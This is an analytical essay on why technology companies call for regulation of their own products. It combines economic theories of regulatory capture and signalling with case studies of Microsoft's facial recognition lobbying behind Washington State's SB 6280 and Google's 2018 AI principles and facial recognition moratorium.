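# What happened after technology firms publicly asked for regulation of their own products

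## Why a company might ask to be regulated, and how to test whether it means it

Since 2018, several companies that sell facial recognition and artificial intelligence have asked governments to pass binding rules on those products. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for a facial recognition law in July 2018. He conceded that such a request "may seem unusual", as AFP's *Microsoft urges regulation of face-recognizing tech* (2018) reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for rules on AI more broadly.

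It is unusual for a company to ask to be regulated. Rules cost money, delay products and bring penalties, and companies in most industries pay lobbyists to prevent them. Some people think such a request comes from conscience, and others think it is a trick. Economists had worked out most of the reasons for both views decades before Microsoft made its request.

A call for regulation is a public statement by a company or its leaders asking government for binding rules on a product the company makes or sells. Companies often announce a moratorium, a market exit or a voluntary commitment alongside it. A moratorium is a pause in selling or using a product, either for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A market exit is an announced end to selling a product or serving a class of customer, with no stated condition for return. A voluntary commitment is a published promise about conduct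 that is not enforced by law. Microsoft's December 2018 blog post *Facial recognition* listed provisions for legislators and six principles for the company itself, and only the provisions were a call for regulation.

Publicly calling for regulation costs a company almost nothing until a legislature acts. If the company declares a moratorium on a product or exits the market, it immediately loses any sales it was making. A voluntary commitment costs whatever the company spends to keep it, and the company can rewrite the commitment.

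### Rules that suit the company

The least flattering explanation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can, and Stigler listed four uses an industry might have for that power: cash subsidies, control over who may enter the trade, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because newcomers claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

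Later writers call this regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In AI, the theory points towards licensing, which forbids developing or releasing a product without government permission. A licence to train large models would be fairly similar to an airline certificate, and a company with a large legal department could get one more easily than a start-up could.

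Stigler's own evidence does not fit the simplest version of this story. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. A large company that asks for licensing therefore risks getting a scheme shaped by its rivals or critics.

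Twelve years after Stigler, Bruce Yandle described the coalitions behind such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle had joined a federal office in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to save industry from needless expense, but found that industry representatives sometimes feared the economists would succeed. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell more when the bars are shut. The presence of sincere campaigners therefore doesn't show why a company supports a rule, and the rule may still be a good one if the company's motive is commercial.

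How could a costly rule make money for a firm that must also obey it? Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked this out for an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Driving rivals out by cutting prices means losing money first. Raising their costs can pay immediately, and a mandatory product standard may exclude them at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The rule pays if it lifts the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it lifts that firm's own average cost:

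ΔMC / (1 + ε / (ε_s × (1 − σ))) > ΔAC

ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. ε is how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price goes up, ε_s is how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If customers will buy at almost any price, ε is close to zero and the price rises by nearly all of ΔMC. If even a small increase drives customers away, ε is very large, the left side approaches zero and the strategy fails.

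However, much of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule is fixed. A safety plan costs roughly the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the earlier theory dealt with variable costs. Fixed costs do harm by making small firms quit or never start, without changing the cost of producing another unit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law requires audits and reports that cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for a firm that takes in $40 million, which would probably close. If ten firms of that smaller size close, they leave $400 million of yearly sales for others to pick up. If the large firm earns 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar it sells, it recovers its $20 million by winning $50 million of those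 sales, an eighth of the total, and it profits from the regulation if it wins more.

If the law instead exempts every firm with revenue under $500 million, the small firms pay nothing and stay open, and the large firm is $20 million poorer. If the large firm still supports the law, it is not trying to raise the small firms' costs, though it may still want to raise those of rivals above the threshold.

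The first pattern occurs in real industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established companies bear US rules on proving new drugs safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Peltzman's point holds even for rules that do good on balance. A transparency law, which makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents without requiring approval before release, will usually cost them much less than licensing, so support for one is weaker evidence of either greed or conscience.

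A company may also make a small concession early to avoid a larger one later. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models this as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. Then the firms produce and sell. The firms' best move is often to cut just enough that organising no longer seems worth the expense. They don't need to cut anything if organising is so expensive that consumers pose no threat, and if it is very cheap, no cut the firms can afford will prevent it.

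The paper's evidence comes from US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and they were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups. Maxwell and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, both sides end up better off than they would after a political fight.

In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but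 also causes delay.

All of this work concerns voluntary restraint. A weak statute would plausibly have the same effect, and in the United States it can have a more thorough one through preemption. Preemption in the legal sense, which is narrower than the sense in the title by Malhotra and colleagues, occurs when a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. A company that faces strict bills in several states could sincerely campaign for a mild federal law because it would override state laws.

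### Wanting a limit that binds everyone

These theories could all apply to a company that has no worries about its product. Some executives and employees do worry, and they have a respectable reason to ask for a law rather than hold back on their own. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explained that reason in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while they worked at OpenAI, an affiliation worth bearing in mind. Careful development takes time and money. Where coming first brings a large reward, a company that cuts its safety work improves its chances, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The companies end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, because they would all do better if none of them cut safety work, but each expects to gain by cutting its own.

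The economist Thomas Schelling had found the same pattern in ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes a player who thought it was foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one because the other players didn't. The player said nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

The table below gives illustrative payoffs for two AI companies deciding whether to pause a risky product. Each number combines profit with the harm the company wants to avoid, and higher is better. Firm A's payoff comes first.

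| | Firm B pauses | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and each gets 1. A law that made both pause would give each of them 3, so a firm can refuse to pause alone and still sincerely want the law.

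At first, an insincere company behaves exactly like a sincere one. If A's payoff from a joint pause were 0.5 instead of 3, A would prefer that both companies continue. It would still continue, and could still call for rules for everyone. The difference shows only when a legislature takes up a bill that would bind both companies, because a sincere A gains two points if the bill passes and an insincere A loses half a point.

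The excuse also has limits. It assumes that coming first is an advantage, but Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better, in which case a company loses little by restraining itself. A limit can also work without binding everyone. Schelling defines a number *k*, the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even while everyone else carries on. A company that refuses to move until every competitor in the world is bound is claiming that *k* equals the whole industry. That claim needs an argument, though it is sometimes true. Schelling observes that if enough whaling ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint.

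Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at least sorted the steps by this standard in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed the company to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, and said that limits on the rate of AI progress would need other companies and governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A company in the lead may both fear where the race is going and benefit from a rule that preserves its position.

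### Why words are weak evidence

Schelling's hockey article describes a player, Don Awrey, who saw a teammate's head injury and announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said. Schelling remarks that Boston television viewers knew he did not wear one.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and can't be held to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is 50 percent likely to be sincere, and that 90 percent of sincere companies call for regulation, as do 80 percent of insincere ones. Hearing the company call for regulation should raise the observer's confidence to only about 53 percent. If the company instead stops selling a profitable product, which 50 percent of sincere companies would do but only 5 percent of insincere ones, the observer's confidence should rise to about 91 percent.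 Such an act is a costly signal because it requires giving up money or freedom, which a sincere company is more willing to do than an insincere one.

If the company keeps selling, confidence that it is sincere drops only to about 34 percent, because under the payoffs in the table a sincere company also has reason to continue. Failing to stop unilaterally is therefore evidence against a company's sincerity, but not conclusive.

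The sacrifice also has to be one that an insincere company would refuse. Dropping a product that hardly sells is weak evidence of sincerity. A reported sacrifice is also only a claim until somebody checks it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That may well be right, but the evidence would be specific forgone sales and delays, with dates and amounts.

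### Four tests and the records behind them

Four questions separate the cases better than tone or reputation does, and they apply equally to companies known for caution.

One test of whether a company means it is how specific its request was. A call for "sensible rules" commits nobody to anything. A request that names an agency, sets a threshold or includes a draft clause gives legislators something to pass, and critics can quote it later. Specificity does not prove good faith, however, because a company that wants a barrier against newcomers will also be specific.

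One test of whether a company means it is how much the rule would cost the company, taking into account what it would cost competitors. A rule that the company already meets costs it little, and if the rule also puts smaller rivals out of business, the company may make a net gain.

The most informative test is probably the company's position on actual bills, because a bill that binds the whole industry removes the excuse that it can't stop alone. The amendments a company seeks matter more than whether it calls itself a supporter. A company can have honest reasons to oppose a badly drafted bill, so one refusal proves little, but a company that asks for rules year after year and opposes each bill that would bind it is much harder to defend.

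One test is what the company did while no law existed. A company that wants the law to require publishing test results or turning away certain customers could usually do these things already, often without losing much ground to competitors. It would be unfair, though, to expect every sincere company to shut down a product while its competitors keep selling theirs.

The public records that help answer these questions are patchy. US federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent, the bills and agencies it lobbied on and the lobbyists it used. They do not show which side it took on a bill or how much it spent on each, and they omit the names of staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying. The EU's register lists meetings with senior officials and gives annual spending in broad bands. Freedom-of-information releases can show what companies told officials, because they include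 emails and draft amendments. However, they arrive late and with passages blacked out, and the US act does not cover Congress.

Election filings name the donors to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. If a donor is a nonprofit, the filing might not name the people who funded it. The largest gap involves trade associations, because a company can call for rules under its own name while its dues pay for lobbying against them, and the filings will not show whether it objected. A signed letter from the company on a numbered bill is better evidence than any of these filings.

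## Microsoft asks for facial recognition rules and Washington State passes a law, 2018 to 2020

Microsoft's call is a good first case because legislators in its home state soon took up three bills on facial recognition, and the company sent people to testify on all three. Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. It can confirm that a traveller matches a passport photo or search a database to identify a stranger, and most of the argument in Washington State was about the second use.

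### What Smith asked for in 2018

Smith wrote under pressure. In February 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. The result made it hard to claim that face software worked equally well for everybody, although guessing sex is a different task from identifying someone.

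Then in June, while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the southern border, people noticed an old Microsoft marketing post about a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. In the post, Microsoft mentioned that ICE might use facial recognition. More than a hundred Microsoft employees signed an open letter asking the company to cancel the contract. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies on civil rights, was already campaigning against Amazon's sales of face recognition to police.

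Smith answered on 13 July in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). He wrote that the ICE contract covered email, calendars and document management, not facial recognition. He mentioned the employee protests at Amazon and Salesforce, but described the people who wanted Microsoft to drop ICE only as "some". He asked Congress to create a bipartisan expert commission and then to regulate facial recognition. Smith committed Microsoft to very little on what the rules should contain, because he only posed eight questions, including whether public authorities should have to meet a minimum accuracy level and whether people the software misidentifies should have legal rights.

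His reasons for regulation were better than his list. He argued that an elected government should decide how it uses such a tool, and that if one or a few companies held back, governments could buy from the others. This is the collective action problem described earlier, and a fair point about a market with many sellers. By making this argument, he also passed to Congress the protesters' question of whether Microsoft should stop selling to certain agencies.

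By December Smith wanted legislation in 2019. "The time to put a regulatory floor in place is now," he told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to FCW's *Microsoft president calls for government oversight on facial recognition* (2018). The post he published that day did not repeat the request for a commission. It listed provisions that a legislature could more or less copy out:

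- Vendors must explain in plain terms what their software can and can't do.
- Vendors must let independent testers check it for accuracy and unfair bias.
- Trained people must review results before any decision with serious consequences for a consumer.
- Users of the software remain bound by the laws against discrimination.
- Businesses must post a conspicuous notice, and people who then enter the premises have consented.
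- Police may track specified individuals in public only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger or risk of death or serious injury.

The December list left out several of the July questions. It included no minimum accuracy level, no right for people to find out which labelled photographs of them somebody holds, and no remedy for a person wrongly identified. It also replaced the question of prior consent with a proposal for a sign at the door. Smith admitted that consumer groups would want more and that Europe already required more.

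The list also suited Microsoft's position in the market. In the same post, Microsoft reported that a federal evaluation of 127 algorithms had just ranked its own as the most accurate, or nearly so, and complained that some market leaders had escaped academic testing. Having done well, Microsoft had an interest in making its competitors take the tests too. Compulsory testing could also help customers, who had no other reliable way to compare products.

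Microsoft's six principles were fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Most of them bound the company loosely. Microsoft would "strive" for fairness and "encourage" customers to obtain consent. The firmest was a promise not to deploy the technology where it would put democratic freedoms at risk, but Microsoft would be the judge of that risk. The ACLU's Washington chapter replied within a week. Its post, *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018), argued that the best way "is not to build one".

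### The moratorium bill and the privacy bill of 2019

Representative Cindy Ryu introduced House Bill 1654 in January 2019. The ACLU had drafted it, according to a Wired report cited in Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1654* (2019) proposed to bar state and local agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition until three things had happened. The attorney general had to certify that independent testers had examined the five most widely used systems under operating conditions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. A task force of fifteen people from communities with a history of being watched had to report on the likely effects on civil rights. The legislature then had to pass another law that found these conditions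 met and set restrictions on use.

The bill also barred courts from admitting evidence gathered in breach of it, and it let people who were scanned unlawfully sue the state for damages of at least $1,000.

The accuracy condition was severe because, with enough test photographs, even a tiny gap between two groups becomes statistically significant. The ban could therefore have stayed in force against software that was almost equally accurate for every group. Supporters who wanted the ban to last may not have minded, but a company that sold the software had good reason to object to the wording and could have proposed a margin of error instead.

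Sources differ on Microsoft's position on HB 1654. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) lists the company's witness, Natasha Crampton, under "Other", not "Opposed". The report also notes a complaint under that heading that the bill "blocks many positive uses" of the technology. The complaint is almost certainly Microsoft's, because the only other witness listed there came from the Department of Licensing. Wired reported that the company was lobbying against the bill. GeekWire reported that Shankar Narayan of the state ACLU told a Seattle audience that "Microsoft came and lobbied against" a bill to ban the technology until it had been vetted for bias.

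Like Microsoft, sheriffs, police chiefs and Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police, opposed the bill. The Department of Licensing warned that it could no longer issue enhanced driver's licences if the bill passed. One House committee replaced the moratorium with procurement rules. The next committee removed nearly everything else, leaving only a rule that police may not treat a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant. Ryu was one of three committee members who would not recommend what remained of her own bill. It died in the House Rules Committee, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1654* (2019).

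Microsoft wanted Senate Bill 5376, the Washington Privacy Act, a general data protection bill with a section on facial recognition. According to the Washington State Legislature's *2SSB 5376* (2019), the Senate passed it 46 to 1 in March 2019. It barred agencies from "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces" without a court order or an emergency, a phrase that also appears in Smith's December post. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation, and individuals could not sue.

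The House then tried to make the Senate's bill stricter. The version that its technology committee approved required companies to verify, before using facial recognition, that accuracy did not vary at all by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. It also required consent before a company collected any facial data, banned the use of the technology for decisions with legal effects on consumers, and removed the ban on private lawsuits. Microsoft had supported the Senate's bill at every hearing, but the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019) lists Microsoft's Irene Plenefisch among those who opposed the House version at the appropriations committee in April. The ACLU also testified against the House version, which it thought was still too permissive.

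The committee replaced every working provision with a statement of intent. Biometric Update's *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House* reports that seven legislators held five closed-door meetings in three days to revive the bill. According to the ACLU, they met with representatives from Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a state business association. The House never voted on the bill.

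Microsoft complained in *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) that House proposals would have effectively banned the technology in many circumstances, even when police faced an imminent terrorist threat and had no time to get a court order. The terrorism example does not fit the committee's text, which, as summarised by legislative staff, allowed use without a warrant in an emergency involving imminent danger or risk of death. Microsoft may have had another draft in mind. Its broader complaint about an effective ban is stronger, because probably no product on the market could have shown zero variation.

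In 2019 Microsoft backed a bill close to its own list and resisted two that went well beyond it. This was consistent with what Smith had asked for, but it also meant that the company had not yet supported anything it would have found hard to accept.

### Senate Bill 6280, provision by provision

In January 2020 legislators divided the subject between two bills. Senate Bill 6281, a new Washington Privacy Act, covered businesses, and Senate Bill 6280 covered state and local government. Senator Joe Nguyen, who sponsored SB 6280, worked for Microsoft. Washington's legislators serve part-time, so outside jobs are common, but it is unusual for one to write rules for a product that his employer sells.

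The Senate passed SB 6280 by 30 votes to 18. The House rewrote it and passed it 63 to 33. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the House version let people injured by an agency's violations sue to stop them. It also set rules for private businesses, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation. The Senate rejected the House version. A conference committee of both chambers then produced a compromise that the Senate would not adopt, followed by a second that passed narrowly, 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. It dropped the private-sector rules and the right to sue. The staff reports do not record who asked for their removal.

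Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020, and it took effect in July 2021. Its main provisions appear in the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020).

An agency that wants to use facial recognition must first file a notice of intent with its legislative authority, such as a city council. It then writes an accountability report covering the proposed use, the rate of false matches, data security and testing. It must open the report to public review and update it every two years. The House version required the council to vote to adopt the report before the agency could go ahead, but under the law the agency submits the report to the council, which posts it online.

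The agency needs a warrant for ongoing surveillance, real-time or near real-time identification, and persistent tracking, except in "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency that leaves no time to ask a judge, or when it has a court order solely to find or identify a missing person or identify a dead one. Police do not need a warrant for the more common practice of searching a database of photographs for a match to a still image from a shop camera after a theft, but they must complete the paperwork first. The match alone cannot establish probable cause, and the agency must tell a defendant in good time before trial that it used the software.

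An agency that uses the technology for decisions on matters such as loans, housing, insurance, jobs or health care must provide "meaningful human review". State guidance (Washington State, 2023) describes this as review by at least one person with appropriate training and the authority to change the decision. The law does not require the reviewer to spend a set amount of time on a case or follow a particular method for comparing faces.

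Vendors must give outsiders the technical access to test their products for accuracy and unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to produce and implement a plan to reduce it, and the testers must share their data and methods so that the vendor can reproduce the result. Vendors do not have to reveal proprietary data. The provision sets no minimum accuracy that a product must reach before an agency may buy it.

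The act creates no new right to sue. It exempts agencies that federal rules require to use a particular system, identity checks run with federal agencies at airports and seaports, and the licensing department's existing system. Legislators had included a task force with seats for advocacy groups, companies, police and researchers, but Inslee vetoed that section.

| | Smith's list, December 2018 | HB 1654 as introduced, 2019 | SB 6280 as enacted, 2020 |
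|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | Allowed, with limits | Banned until three conditions are met | Allowed after a notice and a public report |
| Live tracking in public | Court order or emergency | Warrant, with no emergency exception | Warrant or emergency; court order for missing or dead people |
| Bias testing | Vendors must allow it | Leading systems must pass it first | Vendors must allow it and act on bad results |
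| Human review | Required for consequential decisions | Not covered | Required for consequential decisions |
| Police evidence | Not covered | Courts exclude unlawful matches | A match alone is not probable cause |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Not covered | Yes, with damages | No |
| Private businesses | Notice, with entry counting as consent | Not covered | Not covered |

The law is clearly based on Smith's list and has little in common with the moratorium bill, but it goes further than the list in places. Smith had asked for a court order before police tracked specified people, and the law extends the warrant rule to real-time identification of anyone. It also adds the public reports and the disclosure to defendants, and it bars agencies from keeping facial recognition records of how people exercise their free speech rights. Microsoft testified for the bill in both chambers.

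The law contains less on private business than Microsoft had asked for. Microsoft's *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy* (2020) backed the companion bill, SB 6281, which would have required shops and other businesses to post notices and get a person's permission before adding their image to a facial recognition database. That was a stricter standard of consent than Smith's sign at the door. *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (2020) explains that the bill failed in March 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on it, which left Washington with no new rules for shops, landlords or employers.

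Most of the work under SB 6280 falls on the agencies that buy facial recognition, which must write reports, train staff and apply for warrants. Washington's cities objected to this workload, and their association asked in a bulletin for one annual report in place of several reports and processes (AWC, 2020). Microsoft might lose some sales to agencies put off by the paperwork, but its direct duties were to provide test access and fix what testers found. It had said publicly since 2018 that it was willing to provide test access.

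Some competitors were less well placed to comply. At the House hearing, where the Security Industry Association testified against the bill, opponents complained that the testing rule disadvantaged small developers, which mostly build for government programmes and have no public version of their software. The opponents wanted federal testing to count instead. This is the pattern that Salop and Scheffman described, although it is hard to tell from one hearing how large the burden would have been.

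### Progress, or a licence to build

Smith called the law "a significant breakthrough" in a post that GZERO Media also carried, as *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. He described it as the first new law by any state or nation devoted exclusively to guardrails on the use of the technology. Illinois had regulated companies' collection of face scans since 2008, but as part of a wider law on biometric data that lets individuals sue. In 2019, California had passed a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, which was narrower than Washington's law but much tougher on the uses it covered. Smith's claim holds best as a claim about breadth, because no earlier state law had covered so many government uses of facial recognition at once.

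The ACLU of Washington thought the law did harm. It had supported HB 1654 and, in 2020, another moratorium, House Bill 2856, which would have stopped government use of facial recognition while the communities most affected decided whether they wanted it at all. It wrote that rules of the kind Microsoft favoured "threaten to legitimize the infrastructural expansion" of face surveillance. An agency that had hesitated to buy a controversial product could now point to a statute with a procedure for buying it. When Inslee signed the bill, the *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* objected in particular to the loss of the task force.

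It also criticized the human review clause. People tend to defer to a computer's answer, a habit called automation bias, so a trained official with the power to overrule the software may seldom do so. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies such reviewers at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that human oversight by itself guarantees nothing, and that much depends on the reviewers' training and time.

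James McMahan, representing the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs, testified against all three bills. Police witnesses argued that people in a public place have no expectation of privacy from an officer who can see them, and that getting a warrant each time would be impractical. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law* noted that the ACLU and the police chiefs opposed the law for essentially opposite reasons.

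SB 6280 is better judged by what Washington would have had without it than by the fact that both sides disliked it. The legislature had cut the 2019 moratorium down to one rule about probable cause, which suggests that the alternative was nothing and that SB 6280 was therefore a gain. But the House had voted 63 to 33 for a version with a right to sue and rules for business, so a stronger law looks at least possible. The ACLU's case is most persuasive when SB 6280 is compared with that stronger law.

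### The copies in other states

Smith said in 2019 that Washington's rules would become the de facto standard worldwide because Microsoft and Amazon would both be subject to them, GeekWire reported. Narayan instead suspected that companies planned to back weak state laws, complain to Congress about the resulting patchwork and ask for something even weaker.

After Nguyen's bill appeared, legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota took up similar bills with nearly identical wording on human review, and Microsoft lobbied for these too, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*. Jameson Spivack, of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, told Quartz that getting ahead of bans and stricter rules let the companies steer the conversation. The shared wording is weaker evidence of Microsoft's influence than it seems, since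 US states often borrow each other's bills and campaigners for moratoriums also circulate model texts. But the lobbying does show that Microsoft was working to get laws passed, which a company that only wanted credit for asking would not need to do.

Microsoft supported California's version, Assembly Bill 2261, and the ACLU opposed it. The bill died in the Assembly's appropriations committee in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Few legislators probably wanted to vote at that time for a bill that set terms for police use of facial recognition.

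### What Microsoft sold, refused and funded

Smith's July 2018 post said that Microsoft had turned down some customers because of the risk to human rights. He gave examples at a conference in April 2019, Reuters reported. A California police agency had wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, and Microsoft refused because the software would misidentify women and minorities too often. It also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as not free. It did agree to supply an American prison. Smith gave no customer names, dates or contract values, so outsiders could not check the refusals.

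In June 2019 Microsoft's venture fund, M12, joined a $74 million funding round for AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. That October NBC News reported that AnyVision's software was powering a secret military surveillance project in the West Bank. Such a project would have breached Microsoft's principle on lawful surveillance, which AnyVision had agreed to follow as a condition of the investment. Microsoft hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm to investigate. They reported in March 2020 that AnyVision's technology was in use at border crossings but had not powered a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank.

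Microsoft sold its stake in AnyVision even though the audit had cleared the company of the main charge. It explained that a minority investor could not supervise a company selling such sensitive technology, and it stopped making minority investments in facial recognition firms. The sale is moderately good evidence that Microsoft's principles had some influence inside the company. However, Microsoft had invested in AnyVision six months after publishing those principles, and it ordered the audit only after journalists had investigated.

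The most awkward records concern Microsoft's attempt to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal drug police, between September 2017 and December 2018. The ACLU sued for these emails under the freedom of information law and published them in June 2020, days after Microsoft had announced a pause in sales to US police. The agency does not appear to have bought the technology. The pitch does not strictly contradict anything Smith wrote, because he never proposed that police should go without facial recognition and his list assumed that they would use it under rules. But Microsoft was offering it to a federal police force that no facial recognition law yet restrained during the same months that Smith published both of his 2018 posts and warned that governments might use it to follow anyone anywhere.

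## Google's AI principles, its 2020 call for AI rules, and the 2025 revision

Unlike Microsoft, which called for a law five months before publishing its own principles, Google published limits on itself in June 2018 and did not call for regulation until January 2020. Its record therefore shows how long a voluntary commitment can last and whether the company ever tried to turn its own limits into law.

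### Project Maven and the June 2018 principles

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 Google employees wrote in an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their demands that Google cancel its work on Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war.

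In the letter, the employees also rejected the argument that rivals would do the work anyway. Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, but the employees wrote that this made the contract no less risky for Google, because its motto ("Don't Be Evil") and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

More than a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Asaro, one of the academics who backed the letter. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract, and days later it published its principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

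Google's *AI at Google: our principles* set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- Tools for surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms".
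- Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law, as most countries understand them.

The promise about overall harm still allowed Google to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The surveillance promise depended on norms that Google didn't name. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague on the day the principles came out, in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

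The weapons promise was firmer, but it may not have covered Maven itself. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labeling objects in drone video is to sort the video, even if an officer later uses the labels to pick a target. Google let the Maven contract lapse, which settled the question for that project but not for others.

Google also said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would seek more such work. When assessing a possible use, it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something for a particular customer. This left Google largely free to sign cloud contracts with defence ministries.

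The employees had asked Google to draft, publish and enforce a policy, and it did the first two. Google alone would judge whether it was following its principles, which included a "willingness to adapt our approach" from the start.

### The facial recognition service that Google did not sell

In December 2018, the month Microsoft published its list for legislators, Google applied its AI principles to facial recognition. Near the end of a blog post about eye disease in Thailand, it wrote that, "unlike some other companies", its cloud division would not sell general-purpose facial recognition APIs until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". An API lets a customer's software use a service such as Google's, so a police force or a shop could have used one to build an identification system.

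This is a moratorium with a condition so vague that outsiders can't tell when it has been met. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted that the post did not specify the questions or whether the police and the military would be barred from buying.

The decision has nevertheless held for almost eight years. Google Cloud's image-analysis service can find a face in a picture and describe its expression, but the service's manual, *Detect faces*, still stated in August 2026 that it does not support recognition of specific individuals. Google made one exception in 2019, with a tool that recognises well-known actors and athletes in film and video. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial 'Celebrity Recognition' API that follows AI Principles* reported that Google did not regard the tool as "general purpose". Google restricts access to the tool and hired the nonprofit BSR to assess its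 effects on human rights.

Google still uses facial recognition, contrary to popular belief. Its 2018 decision never covered home cameras, and its Nest cameras have a feature that recognises familiar visitors. Three class actions, which a court has combined into one case, make the unproven claim that the cameras also scan and store the faces of passers-by who never consented (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*).

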